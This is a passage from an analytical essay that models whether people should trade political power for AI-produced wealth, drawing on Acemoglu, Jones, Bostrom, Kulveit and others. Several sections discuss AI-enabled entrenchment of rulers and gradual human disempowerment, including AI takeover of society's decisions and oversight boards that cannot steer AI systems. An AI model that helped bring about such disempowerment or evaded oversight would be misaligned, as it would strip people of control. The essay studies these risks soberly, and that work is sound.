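Promises can still hold without enforcement if those who make them would lose too much by breaking them. In Acemoglu's model, citizens invest first and the ruler then decides how much of their output to take. If he takes everything, they retreat to less productive work that he can't tax, and he loses revenue in later years. With a discount factor of 0.95, a ruler who is sure to stay in power can be trusted to leave citizens their full incentive to invest if cooperation creates a yearly surplus of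 at least 5 percent of what they produce. If he has a one in ten chance of losing power each year, the surplus has to be at least 14.5 percent, because he cares less about revenue that may go to his successor.

This kind of restraint works only because the ruler needs what the citizens produce. In the model, he also gets income from natural resources, and he keeps all of it whether or not anyone cooperates. Income from AI that replaces workers would be much more like this resource income than like income from citizens' work, because citizens who produce nothing can't punish a ruler by producing less.

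Citizens may still be able to remove a ruler who takes everything. Acemoglu extends the model so that they can try, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. The table gives the smallest share of income for the ruler that makes him at least as well off keeping the deal as taking everything. It applies the model's formula to an economy in which all income comes from resources or AI and none from citizens' work, with a discount factor of 0.95. It assumes that attempts cost almost nothing, that citizens repeat them every year until one works, and that the next ruler keeps the original deal.

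| Chance that an attempt to remove him succeeds | Smallest share the ruler will settle for |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 percent |
| 1 percent | 83 percent |
| 10 percent | 31 percent |
| 50 percent | 5 percent |

With a 10 percent chance of removing the people in charge, citizens who produce nothing could hold out for more than two thirds of the income. This calculation leaves out that a failed attempt can cost people their lives and that a new ruler can be as greedy as the old one. But it suggests that control rights might matter more in an economy that doesn't need workers. Once people can no longer withhold their work, most of the power they have left is the power to remove the people in charge, which is what they would be selling.

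### Why AI might remove the threat for good

In Europe's past the threat of revolt came and went. Some writers on AI think that it could disappear permanently.

The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays on AI and political power, begins by asking why states treat their people better than they did a few centuries ago. It gives three reasons: moral and political ideas changed after the Enlightenment, countries became rich enough to help the poor, and states found that they gained from having free, prosperous and educated people. AI would make countries richer still, and its effect on ideas is hard to predict. The series focuses mainly on how AI would affect the third reason, states' self-interest in treating people well.

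For the past two centuries, a state that wanted to compete with its rivals needed skilled workers, scientists and customers with money to spend, so it had reason to educate people and leave them fairly free. A medieval lord had no such reason to teach his peasants to read. If AI does the work, a state that spends money on schools or pensions has less to spend on the AI systems that keep it ahead of other states. Strikes would not stop the economy either. The essay concludes that people would then depend on the benevolence of those in power, much as they would depend on the benevolence of the butcher and the baker if neither needed customers any more.

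Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about government. States now depend on their citizens to pay taxes, staff the security forces and run the legal system, and AI could weaken all three kinds of dependence.

Governments are funded largely by taxes on people's work, so they have a reason to keep people productive. That reason is weaker in what political scientists call rentier states, which live on oil revenue and other income from abroad. Their governments depend less on their citizens, can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and face less pressure to represent anyone else. A state that lived on taxes on AI profits would be in a similar position.

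A government also can't mistreat its population too badly while it recruits its soldiers and police from that population, since they may refuse orders or let others overthrow it. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its secret police. Autonomous weapons and AI surveillance would reduce that need.

The same technology would make revolt harder. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state with sufficiently advanced AI could predict unrest and suppress it before it put any pressure on the government. Dictators have long tried to do this, but they have had to rely on informers and officers who could change sides.

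People also write, interpret and enforce the laws, including those that let citizens make claims against the state. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if AI takes over much of this work, the law could become so complex that people struggle to use it directly.

In the models above, people receive less later if the threat of revolt weakens or the state needs fewer taxpayers. If AI makes dangerous years rarer, from one in ten to one in fifty, the value of the promised payments in the earlier example falls from 2.9 to about 1.4. If AI also protects a ruler from removal, p approaches zero and he has no reason to settle for less than everything. The people in control would then not need to pay for peace, or to offer votes to make the payments credible.

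People might not notice their loss of power for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence over the economy and the state, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Under relative disempowerment, growth is fast, crime is low and the payments arrive. Kulveit and colleagues think this could turn into absolute disempowerment without anyone planning it, because companies that profit from replacing people would use their money to shape laws and public opinion, which would make them richer.

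*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, including the one from Kulveit and colleagues, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The models above give some reason to take this objection seriously. If progress stalls while states still need human soldiers, engineers or taxpayers, the public keeps some of its leverage and has time to react when it sees its influence slipping. How much time it has depends on which jobs AI takes over first, and jobs in the security forces probably matter more than office jobs.

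A second doubt is whether self-interest is what made states kinder. If ideas mattered more, as they seem to have for women's suffrage, good treatment could outlast its economic usefulness. The Intelligence Curse uses Norway as its best case and describes a richer, more unequal and much more static future version of it. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, while the rentier states that worry Kulveit and colleagues mostly had weaker institutions when the money arrived. If having democracy before the money is what matters, countries that enter the AI age as democracies have better prospects than the oil comparison implies, as long as they don't trade their democracy for the income.

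The Intelligence Curse also argues that a deal would be hard to reopen later. It relies on *The Great Leveler*, a history which concludes that large reductions in inequality have come from total war, revolution, state collapse, or pandemics, and almost never from political choice. Acemoglu and Robinson's British figures are hard to reconcile with this. They report that the Gini coefficient for income in England and Wales fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901, a period without any of these disasters. They admit that the data are unreliable, and at least one historian disputes the pattern. If the figures are roughly right, the threat of revolution can reduce inequality without an actual revolution, but this doesn't help people who can't make such a threat.

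The models also treat the people in control as a single player. In practice, several companies, parties and generals may compete, and one of them might seek public support against the others, as has often happened in ordinary politics. But the public is a useful ally only if its votes still count or its members can still fight, so competition may preserve the public's power more easily than it can restore it.

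### Devices meant to make transfers hold

Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping a gradual loss of human influence. Making a particular transfer hard to cancel is a narrower task, and there are several ways to attempt it.

The simplest approach is to give people assets rather than payments. In the well example, the tenth family would hand over part of the aquifer instead of delivering water every day. South Korea's 1949 land reform redistributed half of the country's farmland, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter of its farmland between 1949 and 1953. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that both governments were responding to the threat of communism, and that both countries stayed fairly equal even though they did not become democracies until much later. Families who owned land could build up wealth without further payments, so they depended less on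 the elite's promises.

This is probably the best precedent for the bargain, since people got lasting wealth without getting votes. However, the farmers worked the land themselves, and governments that feared a communist revolution had good reason to keep them content. A share in an AI company is an entry in a register. Even if the law stops recipients from selling it, the company can dilute it by issuing new shares, and the government can tax or cancel it. An asset is safer than a payment, which ends if nobody makes it, because someone has to act to take an asset away. But the owner still depends on courts and police for protection.

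Voting shares go further, because their owners can replace the directors of a company that stops paying. The Sanders bill, for example, would give half of the votes to a public commission. These votes depend on company law, so they protect the public against a company only while the state is on the public's side. They offer much less protection against the state itself, which is the danger in Acemoglu's argument. Votes on a board also do little if the directors can't steer the AI systems that run the company. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same problem in government, where oversight boards could continue to exist formally but struggle to control what the systems do.

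A country could also write the transfer into its constitution. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that the separation of powers in the United States was partly meant to restrict what later governments could do, and they note that social security programs seem harder to cut than other kinds of redistribution. One reason may be that millions of voters expect the money and would vote against a party that took it away. A guarantee to people who had given up their votes would lose that support and would depend on judges, and on officials willing to carry out the judges' orders.

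The vote itself can be taken back. Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that the elite can't reverse an extension of the franchise, because they argue that it is hard to exclude people who have the vote and have formed parties. But France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, and within a few years new restrictions had taken the vote from 2.8 million men and Louis Napoleon had seized power in a coup. So control rights are more secure than a promise, but the people who hold them still have to be able to defend them.

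AI may offer a safeguard that earlier societies didn't have. The Intelligence Curse says that AI armies could be easier to control than human ones, because programmers can write permissions into code instead of relying on social norms. It also expects fewer people to have a say in what these armies do, and it is unsure whether the two changes together would make coups easier or harder. These permissions could protect the public if several independent bodies, such as a court and a legislature, had to consent before the systems acted against citizens or stopped a payment. That would replace some of the protection that soldiers have provided by disobeying orders. How well it worked would depend on who can change the code, who can check that the systems follow it, and whether anyone could build a second army without the restriction.

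Outside enforcement would address the commitment problem most directly, since the problem is that no higher authority can make a state keep its promises. Acemoglu and Robinson mention that ties to international institutions can help governments commit to future policies. These ties work best when other countries lose something if a government breaks its word, as with a trade agreement. Other governments lose little when a state stops paying its own citizens, so they have less reason to act, and a state that leads in AI may be too strong for them to punish.

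People in other countries are in an even weaker position. The Intelligence Curse predicts that states would find it hard to extend a basic income to non-citizens, even though AI may take their work too. A farmer in Kenya or a programmer in India has no US vote to give up in exchange for an income. If American AI profits funded an income for either of them, whether it continued would depend on American voters' or owners' willingness to pay and on what the Kenyan or Indian government could offer or withhold in return.

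## How large a transfer would have to be

If the tenth family's promise were certain to hold, diminishing marginal utility would give the other nine families no reason to reject it. Suppose relative power determines only a family's share, s, of total output, Y, and the future is otherwise certain. The family consumes s × Y, so it should choose the arrangement with the larger product. Ten percent of 1,000 litres a day is 100 litres, while 1 percent of 50,000 is 500, so the family should prefer the smaller share at every value of η.

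The fact that rich people gain little from further growth is therefore not enough reason for them to protect their share, because a bigger share also reaches them as extra consumption, which loses value just as fast. If a person's share halves while output doubles, their consumption stays the same, whether η is 0.5 or 3.

Curvature matters again once payments vary over time. Suppose the nine families received ten times today's water for 15 years, then a tenth of today's water for another 15. At η = 1 the good and bad years cancel out, because each good year adds 2.3 units of utility and each bad year takes away 2.3. At η = 2 a good year adds only 0.9 and a bad year takes away 9. If the families could store water safely, they could avoid this loss by spreading the water evenly over the 30 years.

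A transfer may also have to make up for things other than consumption that power brings, such as physical safety or a say in public decisions. Suppose a family values its say at one unit of utility a year. At η = 1, a guaranteed transfer would have to multiply the family's consumption by 2.7 to make up for losing that say, and at η = 1.5 it would have to multiply it by four. At η = 2, no transfer would be enough, because any increase in consumption, however large, adds less than one unit.

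Most of the argument about power, though, depends on risk.

### The break-even risk

The following calculation is only an illustration and comes from no published model. Someone consumes c0 today, and whoever wants their power offers them k times as much. If they accept, there is a chance p that they end up permanently at fallback consumption, cL. If they refuse, they keep c0 for certain. Accepting is worthwhile as long as

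(1 − p) × u(k·c0) + p × u(cL) ≥ u(c0)

Solving for p gives the break-even risk, the highest added chance of the fall that the transfer makes up for:

p* = [u(k·c0) − u(c0)] / [u(k·c0) − u(cL)]

This is what the transfer adds, divided by how far the person drops if they lose it. The table shows p* when the fallback is a tenth of today's consumption.

| Transfer, as a multiple of today's consumption | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
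|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 12% | 5% |
| 10 | 50% | 24% | 9% |
| 100 | 67% | 29% | 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 31% | 10% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 32% | 10% |

At η = 2, raising the offer from ten times today's consumption to a thousand times increases the risk worth accepting by only about one percentage point. The transfer needed therefore rises steeply as the risk nears 10 percent. A 5 percent risk requires 1.9 times today's consumption, a 9 percent risk requires 9.1 times, and a 9.9 percent risk requires about 90 times. At 10 percent, no amount is enough. At η = 1, some amount is always enough, but it becomes absurdly large at high risks. A 50 percent risk requires ten times today's consumption, and a 90 percent risk requires a billion times.

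The limit exists because utility has a ceiling when η is above 1. As k grows without end, p* approaches

(cL / c0)^(η − 1)

which is the distance from today's consumption to the top of the utility scale, divided by the distance from the fallback to the top. No transfer of any size makes up for a higher risk than this.

| Fallback, as a share of today's consumption | η = 1.25 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
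|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 84% | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| One tenth | 56% | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| One hundredth | 32% | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |

The claim that almost no transfer is large enough holds in the lower right of this table and fails in the upper left. Most of the pooled and survey estimates of η lie between 1.2 and 1.6. In that range, the ceiling on the probability of falling to a tenth of today's consumption is roughly a quarter to two thirds. On those estimates, a person who thinks the probability is 5 percent should accept a large enough offer. A person who expects destitution, or who thinks the probability is close to 50 percent, should probably refuse.

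The offer looks worse if people could get rich without giving up power. c0 should then be what they would have if they kept power, rather than what they have today. If a jointly bought pump would give all ten families ten times as much water, a fallback of a tenth of today's water is a hundredth of what they could have had. At η = 1.5, the ceiling then drops from 32 percent to 10 percent.

### When keeping power is risky too

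People who keep their power can still end up poor, since a coup may succeed or voters may choose badly. If p0 is the chance of falling to cL despite keeping power, the total risk that an unlimited transfer can make up for rises to

p0 + (1 − p0) × (cL / c0)^(η − 1)

With a fallback of one tenth, η = 2 and p0 at 20 percent, people should accept a total risk of at most 28 percent. The added risk they should accept shrinks from 10 percentage points to 8, because in a fifth of cases they would have fallen anyway. Someone who thinks democracy has a 60 percent chance of failing in the age of AI should accept a deal with a 62 percent risk if it pays enough. The dispute is then mostly about how much safer people are with power than without it, and the reasons the danger may grow when they lose power matter more than the size of the payment.

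A small yearly risk adds up. A 1 percent chance each year that the payments will end becomes a 26 percent chance over 30 years, because 0.99 to the 30th power is about 0.74. The 26 percent figure overstates the loss a little, since someone whose payments stop in year 25 has already had many good years. If people discount the future by 3 percent a year, a permanent 1 percent yearly risk is as bad as a one-time risk of 25 percent at the start. At that discount rate, for a thousandfold transfer and a fallback of one tenth, the highest acceptable yearly risk is about 9 percent at η = 1, 1.3 percent at η = 1.5 and 0.33 percent at η = 2.

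The same method shows how long a transfer must last if people know it will end. With the same discount rate, fallback and thousandfold payment, about ten years are enough at η = 1, but it takes 39 years at η = 1.5 and 77 at η = 2.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The closest published model concerns extinction rather than power. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the Stanford economist Charles I. Jones examines how much risk to human survival society should accept for faster growth.

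In the simpler version of Jones's model, society decides how many years, T, to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate g and adds a chance δ that everyone dies. Jones treats all the growth and all the danger as arriving at once, after which survivors consume the same amount forever. Utility is the standard formula plus a constant, which Jones sets so that death has zero utility and life has positive utility. He writes γ for η.

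Setting the constant requires an estimate of how much people value their lives. A typical American estimate puts the value of preventing a 40-year-old's death at around $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption of $40,000. Running the AI for one more year then brings a gain of g but carries a chance δ of losing something worth six years' consumption. It is worth continuing until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, rises from 6 to g/δ.

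Jones takes g to be 10 percent, compared with average American growth of 2 percent a year over the past 150 years, and δ to be 1 percent, a figure he says he made up. The target, g/δ, is therefore 10. At η = 1 the value of life rises with the logarithm of consumption, so it reaches 10 only after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold. Under these assumptions, society should accept the 33 percent risk of extinction that accumulates over those 40 years.

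At η = 2 the value of life rises much faster and reaches 10 after consumption has grown by 57 percent, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4 percent risk. At η = 3 it reaches 10 after 2.4 years, with a 2 percent risk.

Even with logarithmic utility, the one-in-three result depends heavily on the yearly risk, which is a made-up number. If that risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the target drops to 5, which is below the value Americans already put on a year of life, so society should never start.

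Jones also points out that poor people should be more willing to gamble, and his formula bears this out. At η = 2, someone who lives on half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own consumption. Even at a 2 percent yearly risk of extinction, which the average American rejects, they would run the AI for more than five years and accept a total risk of 10 percent. The bargain over power probably works the same way. A person who already lives near the fallback has little to lose, so the poorest people would be the first to sell their votes.

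In the richer version, society decides once whether to adopt the AI, and any extinction happens immediately. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. Jones compares 10 percent growth with a singularity, a hypothetical event that makes consumption infinite. The table shows the highest acceptable risk of extinction in each case. The last two columns assume that AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy.

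| η | 10 percent growth | Singularity | 10 percent growth, longer lives | Singularity, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

At η = 1 or below, society should accept any risk short of certain death in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that many economists prefer values above 1. His objection is a judgment about what a sensible society would do, and the happiness surveys give a more direct reason to think η is a little above 1.

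At η = 2, a singularity is worth barely more than 10 percent growth, and its break-even risk of 7.1 percent follows from the ceiling on that risk. With Jones's constant, being dead is as bad as consuming a seventh of what Americans consume today, so the ceiling is one seventh, or 14 percent. The break-even risk is half that because people who refuse the AI still get 2 percent growth every year, so they have more to lose than today's living standard.

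### Longer lives

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than infinite wealth does. At η = 3, halving the death rate raises it from 1.9 percent to 27 percent. Jones explains that the benefit and the danger are both measured in years of life. A person can trade a chance of dying now for a smaller chance of dying every year afterward, so the diminishing marginal utility of consumption doesn't affect the comparison. Jones (2025) made the same point in slides, remarking that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, while people do need more years to enjoy what they have.

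The result is even stronger for people who care a lot about the far future. Jones lowers the discount rate until later generations count for almost as much as the present one. Without medical progress, the acceptable risk for a singularity at η = 2 falls from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent, because there is more to lose. With a halved death rate, it rises to 91 percent. He worries that faster population growth might explain this increase, so he also tries a world where the same number of people are born each year. Doubling lifespans in that world doubles total wellbeing, and a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing without discounting would accept a 50 percent chance of extinction for that gain.

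The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this argument furthest in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only people alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that AI far more capable than humans could hold their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If launching it carries a risk of death x, it raises their life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years, x would have to be below 33 percent.

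This counts a year at age 1,390 as equal to a year at 30, an assumption Bostrom then drops. He takes a curvature of 0.26 for years of life from health economics, which would lower the maximum acceptable risk only from 97 percent to about 93. Discounting matters much more. On the same death rates, someone who discounts the future by 3 percent a year should accept a risk of at most 44 percent. That is still a large gamble, but the figure would change substantially with a small change in either the discount rate, which is ordinary, or the medical forecast, which is extraordinary.

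Bostrom compares the launch to risky heart surgery rather than Russian roulette, since everyone will die anyway without it. But patients consent to their own surgery, and a launch would put everyone at risk whether or not they consented. He accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. A vote on an AI bargain might split along the same lines.

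### How low the floor is

The acceptable risk depends as much on how bad the worst outcome is as on η. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) illustrates this by extending Jones's model to AI that takes over society's main decisions, with catastrophe possible at the takeover or decades later. In their preferred case, with η = 1.5, a discount rate of 3 percent and growth of 30 percent a year, Growiec and Prettner conclude that society should accept a risk of immediate catastrophe only if the probability is below 0.28 percent. (One sentence in the paper misprints this as 0.0028 percent.) At η = 1 the limit is 45 percent, and at η = 2 it is about 0.001 percent.

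For η = 2, that is thousands of times stricter than Jones's 4.9 percent. Growiec and Prettner use nearly the same formula for utility as Jones, but they set the level of consumption at which life is no better than death much lower. Their results imply that this level is about 1/47,000 of today's consumption, which for an American with $40,000 a year is less than a dollar a year. They describe it as minimum subsistence, but nobody could survive on it. With the level set this low, utility today is already so close to its upper limit that infinite wealth adds almost nothing. If the level were a dollar a day, about 1/110 of today's American consumption, the ceiling on the break-even risk would be about 10 percent at η = 1.5 and 0.9 percent at η = 2. Their finding that society should be cautious when η is above 1 would still hold, but their exact limits would not.

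In their model, the planner would accept an AI that was certain to cause extinction only if extinction were at least 196 years away at η = 1.5, or 42 years away at η = 1. Patient people accept a higher immediate risk at η = 1, because they value the long boom that follows if all goes well, but they require a later date if extinction is certain. If the danger keeps growing along with consumption, the planner in the preferred case should never accept the AI.

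harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post, changes how the model treats population instead. It supposes that AI raises population growth from 1 percent to 2 percent a year. Jones's version accepts a 30 percent risk with longer lives, and counting the extra people raises that to 52 percent. Making the planner strongly averse to gambling with the number of people brings it down to 8 percent. This dispute has little bearing on the bargain over power, because people who lose power are still alive.

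harsimony's warning about repetition applies to both. A society that accepts a large gamble at every turning point will almost surely lose one of them in the end. People might also give up power in instalments, each of which seems safe enough. Ten deals with a 5 percent risk each add up to a 40 percent chance of the fall. With η at 2, a careful person would stop after the first. Once they had ten times today's consumption, a fallback of a tenth of today's level would be a hundredth of what they had, and they should refuse any further risk above 1 percent.

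### Losing power instead of life

Jones had good evidence on how much people pay to avoid death, but there is much less on how bad it would be to live under someone else's complete control. Growiec and Prettner count both extinction and permanent disempowerment as doom, and their calculations treat the two as equally bad. That overstates the harm of disempowerment if the people in control are generous, and may understate it if they are cruel.

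With Jones's constant at η = 2, life today has a utility of 6, unlimited wealth a utility of 7, and death a utility of 0. Life on half of today's consumption has a utility of 5, so a fall to that level loses a sixth as much utility as death, and the break-even risk can be as high as 50 percent rather than 14. But life on a tenth of today's consumption has a utility of −3, which is worse than death. Utility reaches zero at about $5,700 a year, or about $11,000 at η = 3. Billions of people live on less and do not wish they were dead, so the formula is plainly wrong for low incomes. It is therefore least reliable for the deepest falls in consumption, which matter most to the argument about power.

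Medical progress also complicates the calculation, because it adds years of life while the danger is a loss of consumption. Suppose that AI doubles people's lifespans and that the fallback is half of today's consumption. If everyone gets the treatment whether or not they give up power, the ceiling on acceptable risk stays at 50 percent. If only those who accept the bargain get it, and they lose it when the payments stop, the ceiling rises to 89 percent. If they keep the treatment even after the payments stop, they should accept any level of risk, since the formula values a doubled lifespan at half of today's consumption more than a normal lifespan at today's level. Anyone trying to buy out the public therefore has a strong reason to include longer life in the offer, which gives the public a strong reason to insist that treatment not depend on accepting it.

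Extinction would kill the AI's owners too, so even a selfish owner has some reason to be careful. Growiec and Prettner worry that a few unusually bold political and business leaders will take that risk for everyone. If the risk is instead that other people lose power, leaders don't need to be bold to take it. They keep the power that others lose, so even a high chance of that loss may not deter them.

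Jones notes that his model treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 10 percent of people, since each person's risk is 10 percent in both cases. Many people feel that extinction is worse. For the loss of power, there is also a practical difference. If a tenth of the public lost its income, the other nine tenths could still help or protest, but if everyone lost power at once, nobody would be able to help.

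*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) shows that a constant yearly risk of extinction works like a higher discount rate, because people have less reason to plan for years that may never come, so acknowledging the risk reduces the incentive to prevent it. People who may lose their income still have reason to plan for the future, because they will have to live through the years after the loss.

*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) complements Jones's model by looking at financial markets and at people who lose their economic position. It separates ordinary households from the owners of AI. Households would like to protect themselves by buying shares in the AI that may displace them, but much of that capital doesn't exist yet, so they may veto AI development that would make society as a whole better off. Government transfers can help, and they work better the more AI raises output, because the owners' gains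 grow while taxation wastes a fixed proportion of the money it transfers. The paper varies the tax rate to see how much households gain. If households gave up power in exchange for wealth, they would no longer have any say over that rate, and their gains from a very large economy would depend on whether somebody else chose to keep taxing it.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) accepts that these models are indispensable but objects more broadly that a goal stated only as consumption, total utility or survival leaves out much of what makes a life good. This objection usually strengthens the case for refusing to trade power for wealth, because a say in public life is one of the things left out. It could weaken that case if people with more money and free time came to value other things more than politics.

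People who are offered only extra consumption in exchange for power lose less by waiting. In Bostrom's models, the best policy is often to move quickly to very capable AI and then pause only briefly before using it fully, mainly because people keep dying of other causes in the meantime. That reason doesn't apply to an offer of extra consumption alone. People can refuse it this year and accept next year if the terms improve, but if they accept, they may not be able to change their minds.

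Besides accepting or refusing the bargain, people could pay to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, estimates that Americans should be willing to pay about $100,000 each, more than a year's output per person, to avoid a 1 percent chance of death. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1 percent of national output every year on reducing the risk from AI is justified, even if future generations are given no weight.

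The break-even formula gives a similar result for power, and it is most striking for large transfers. Someone with a 99 percent chance of consuming a thousand times today's level and a 1 percent chance of falling to a tenth of it would, at η = 1, be equally well off with about 910 times today's consumption and no risk. The equivalent falls to about 250 times at η = 1.5 and 9.9 times at η = 2, where they would give up 99 percent of the transfer to remove a 1 percent risk. By this reasoning, the nine families should ask the tenth for much less water and keep enough votes to protect it.

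## The reply that a small share of a vast economy is enough

The nine families might not need much of the tenth family's water. All ten families together now draw 1,000 litres a day. If the tenth family raised the well's yield a thousandfold, 1 percent of it would be 10,000 litres, ten times what the whole valley uses today, and the tenth family would still have 990,000 litres. People who think the argument about power exaggerates the danger often reason this way. They agree that extra consumption quickly loses value, and they point out that this is also true for the people in control.

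### What generosity costs the giver

At η = 1, giving up 1 percent of one's consumption lowers one's utility by 0.01, while a tenfold rise in a recipient's consumption raises the recipient's utility by 2.3. Each recipient therefore gains about 230 times what the giver loses, and one giver could have millions of recipients.

So the people in control would hardly need to care about anyone else. Suppose a single ruler owned the whole economy, 8 billion others lived on whatever he gave them, and he valued each stranger's wellbeing at a trillionth of his own. He would keep giving until another dollar was worth as much, by his weighting, in a stranger's hands as in his. With logarithmic utility, he would give away A/(1 + A) of everything, where A is the total weight he puts on everyone else's wellbeing. Here A is 0.008, so he would give away about 0.8 percent. If he valued each stranger's wellbeing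 at a billionth of his own, he would give away 89 percent. The share doesn't depend on the size of the economy, so the amount each person receives grows as the economy does.

The same reasoning applies to trade. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) argues that diminishing returns help cooperation in general, because someone who would gain little from using a resource can give it away or trade it instead.

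Diminishing marginal utility also gives everyone else a reason not to fight for more. Suppose the economy grows a thousandfold, and the public can either accept a secure 1 percent of it, which is ten times what the public consumes today, or fight for the whole. Winning would raise its consumption to a thousand times today's level, and losing would cut it to a tenth of today's level. The table shows how likely victory would have to be for fighting to make sense.

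| η | Chance of winning needed to justify a fight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 percent |
| 1 | 50 percent |
| 1.5 | 91 percent |
| 2 | 99 percent |

If the first 1 percent really is secure, most people should be content with it on any of the main estimates of η.

### Moons, shares and retirement homes

The idea reached a wide audience in January 2026 through *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Some well-paid people in Silicon Valley feared joining a "permanent underclass" of people who own nothing when AI takes over paid work and can never rise afterwards. Alexander told them to stop worrying. He thinks AI will probably lead either to extinction or to plenty for everyone, and that only a small share of possible futures ends with a few oligarchs in control. Even then, he wrote, people would be fine.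 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth, so Alexander's worst case is owning a habitable moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

After many readers objected to the moon example, Alexander admitted that he got the tone wrong and restated the argument more soberly in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grows a hundredfold, someone with $25,000 in the stock market now would have $2.5 million. People without savings could stay as well off as they are today if charity and government together redistributed 1 percent of wealth. If the economy grows a millionfold, 0.0001 percent would be enough. Americans currently redistribute about 2 percent of income through charity and 25 percent through government.

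He doesn't assume the 25 percent will last. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, he argued that redistribution may well shrink once states need their citizens' work less. But he thinks even a tiny remainder might prevent catastrophic poverty.

The savings example is weaker than the redistribution example because it works only if the companies people can invest in today grow as fast as the economy.

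A similar calculation works for the whole world. If American billionaires gave 1 percent of their wealth to people in other countries, their wealth would have to double 16 times, a roughly 65,000-fold increase, before the gift came to about $500,000 for every person on Earth. That would take a few years if their wealth doubled every few months, and 116 years if it grew 10 percent a year. Some of the writers who fear a fixed ruling class accept calculations like this one, and mainly object that nobody outside that class could change anything.

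The harder half of the reply is that people's small share could be secure, which the economist Robin Hanson has argued since 2009. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he asks readers to imagine having to move to another country. They would look for a place where they could prosper and where the law limited theft and violence, and they wouldn't care much how the inhabitants answered surveys about values. Hanson thinks that once robots are vastly more capable than people, the choice is like picking a country to retire in. People would have no useful skills to sell, but if the robots used the same law to keep the peace with people as among themselves, people could live comfortably on their savings in a very rich world.

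He made the comparison more directly after speaking to a group of retired people. In *Retiring Humans*, on Overcoming Bias, he complains that many people think only empathy stops the rest of us from killing retirees and taking their property. He believes there are economic reasons too. Retirees' savings depend on the same contracts and courts as everyone else's, so robbing them would also weaken the law that protects the robber's own property.

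One forum reply, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are*, grants that law matters more than similar tastes, but distinguishes similar tastes from actually wanting someone else to do well. A world that wanted above all to please you would, in principle, be worth far more to you than any gains from trade with it. That is true, but it doesn't help anyone who can't rely on the world wanting this.

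### The years before the economy is vast

A small share is enough only after the economy has grown a great deal. The share needed to keep everyone at today's average consumption is one divided by the factor by which the economy has grown. That is half of output after the economy has doubled and a tenth after it has grown tenfold. The share falls to one percent after hundredfold growth, which takes 48 years at 10 percent a year and 18 years at 30 percent.

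If governments kept redistributing 25 percent of income, fourfold growth would be enough. That would take about 15 years at the slower growth rate and 5 at the faster one. The difference between 5 years and 48 is a long time to live on too little, and it depends mostly on tax rates. People would therefore rely on their votes most in the early years, when offers to buy those votes would probably arrive. Alexander concedes part of this, expecting that people in the first industries AI disrupts may have a very bad time, possibly for longer than their savings last.

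Some goods, such as land near a city, don't become more plentiful as the economy grows, so a 1 percent share of the economy buys only about 1 percent of them. A person could consume ten times as much medicine and manufactured goods as today and still be unable to afford to stay in their own neighbourhood.

### Owners who never have enough

The ruler in the earlier calculation had logarithmic utility. Some owners might instead value every extra dollar equally, for example because they want to fill as many galaxies as possible with thinking machines. Such an owner would still give something if he cared about people a little, but the gift wouldn't grow with his wealth, because his own last dollar would always be worth the same to him. If he would give each person $20,000 a year from an economy ten times today's size, he would also give $20,000 from one a million times larger. People might be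 comfortable on that, but they couldn't expect to share in the growth. If he would give only $200, they couldn't live on it however rich he became.

Owners might also care about rank. Alexander imagines someone who wasted the last interesting years of human history to own a moon 20 percent bigger than the neighbours'. Owners who care about rank could still accept redistribution through taxes, since a 1 percent tax on every owner leaves their order unchanged. But they would be less willing to give voluntarily, because an owner who gives alone falls behind the others. And if an owner enjoys standing far above ordinary people, giving them wealth reduces that enjoyment, a loss the formula leaves out.

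Evidence on how the rich behave today suggests they would give away a small but positive share. The forum discussion *Aligned AI is dual use technology* includes claims that billionaires are mostly selfish and don't become much less so after their wealth has grown by several orders of magnitude, and that the median American gives nothing to fight global poverty. The claim about billionaires roughly matches the logarithmic formula, in which the share given away doesn't depend on wealth. It suggests that people who become much richer will give away about the same share as they do today.

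The second claim is less damaging than it looks, because even people who care a little about strangers give nothing until they are much richer. But a person who gives nothing may not care at all, and in that case no amount of growth would lead them to give.

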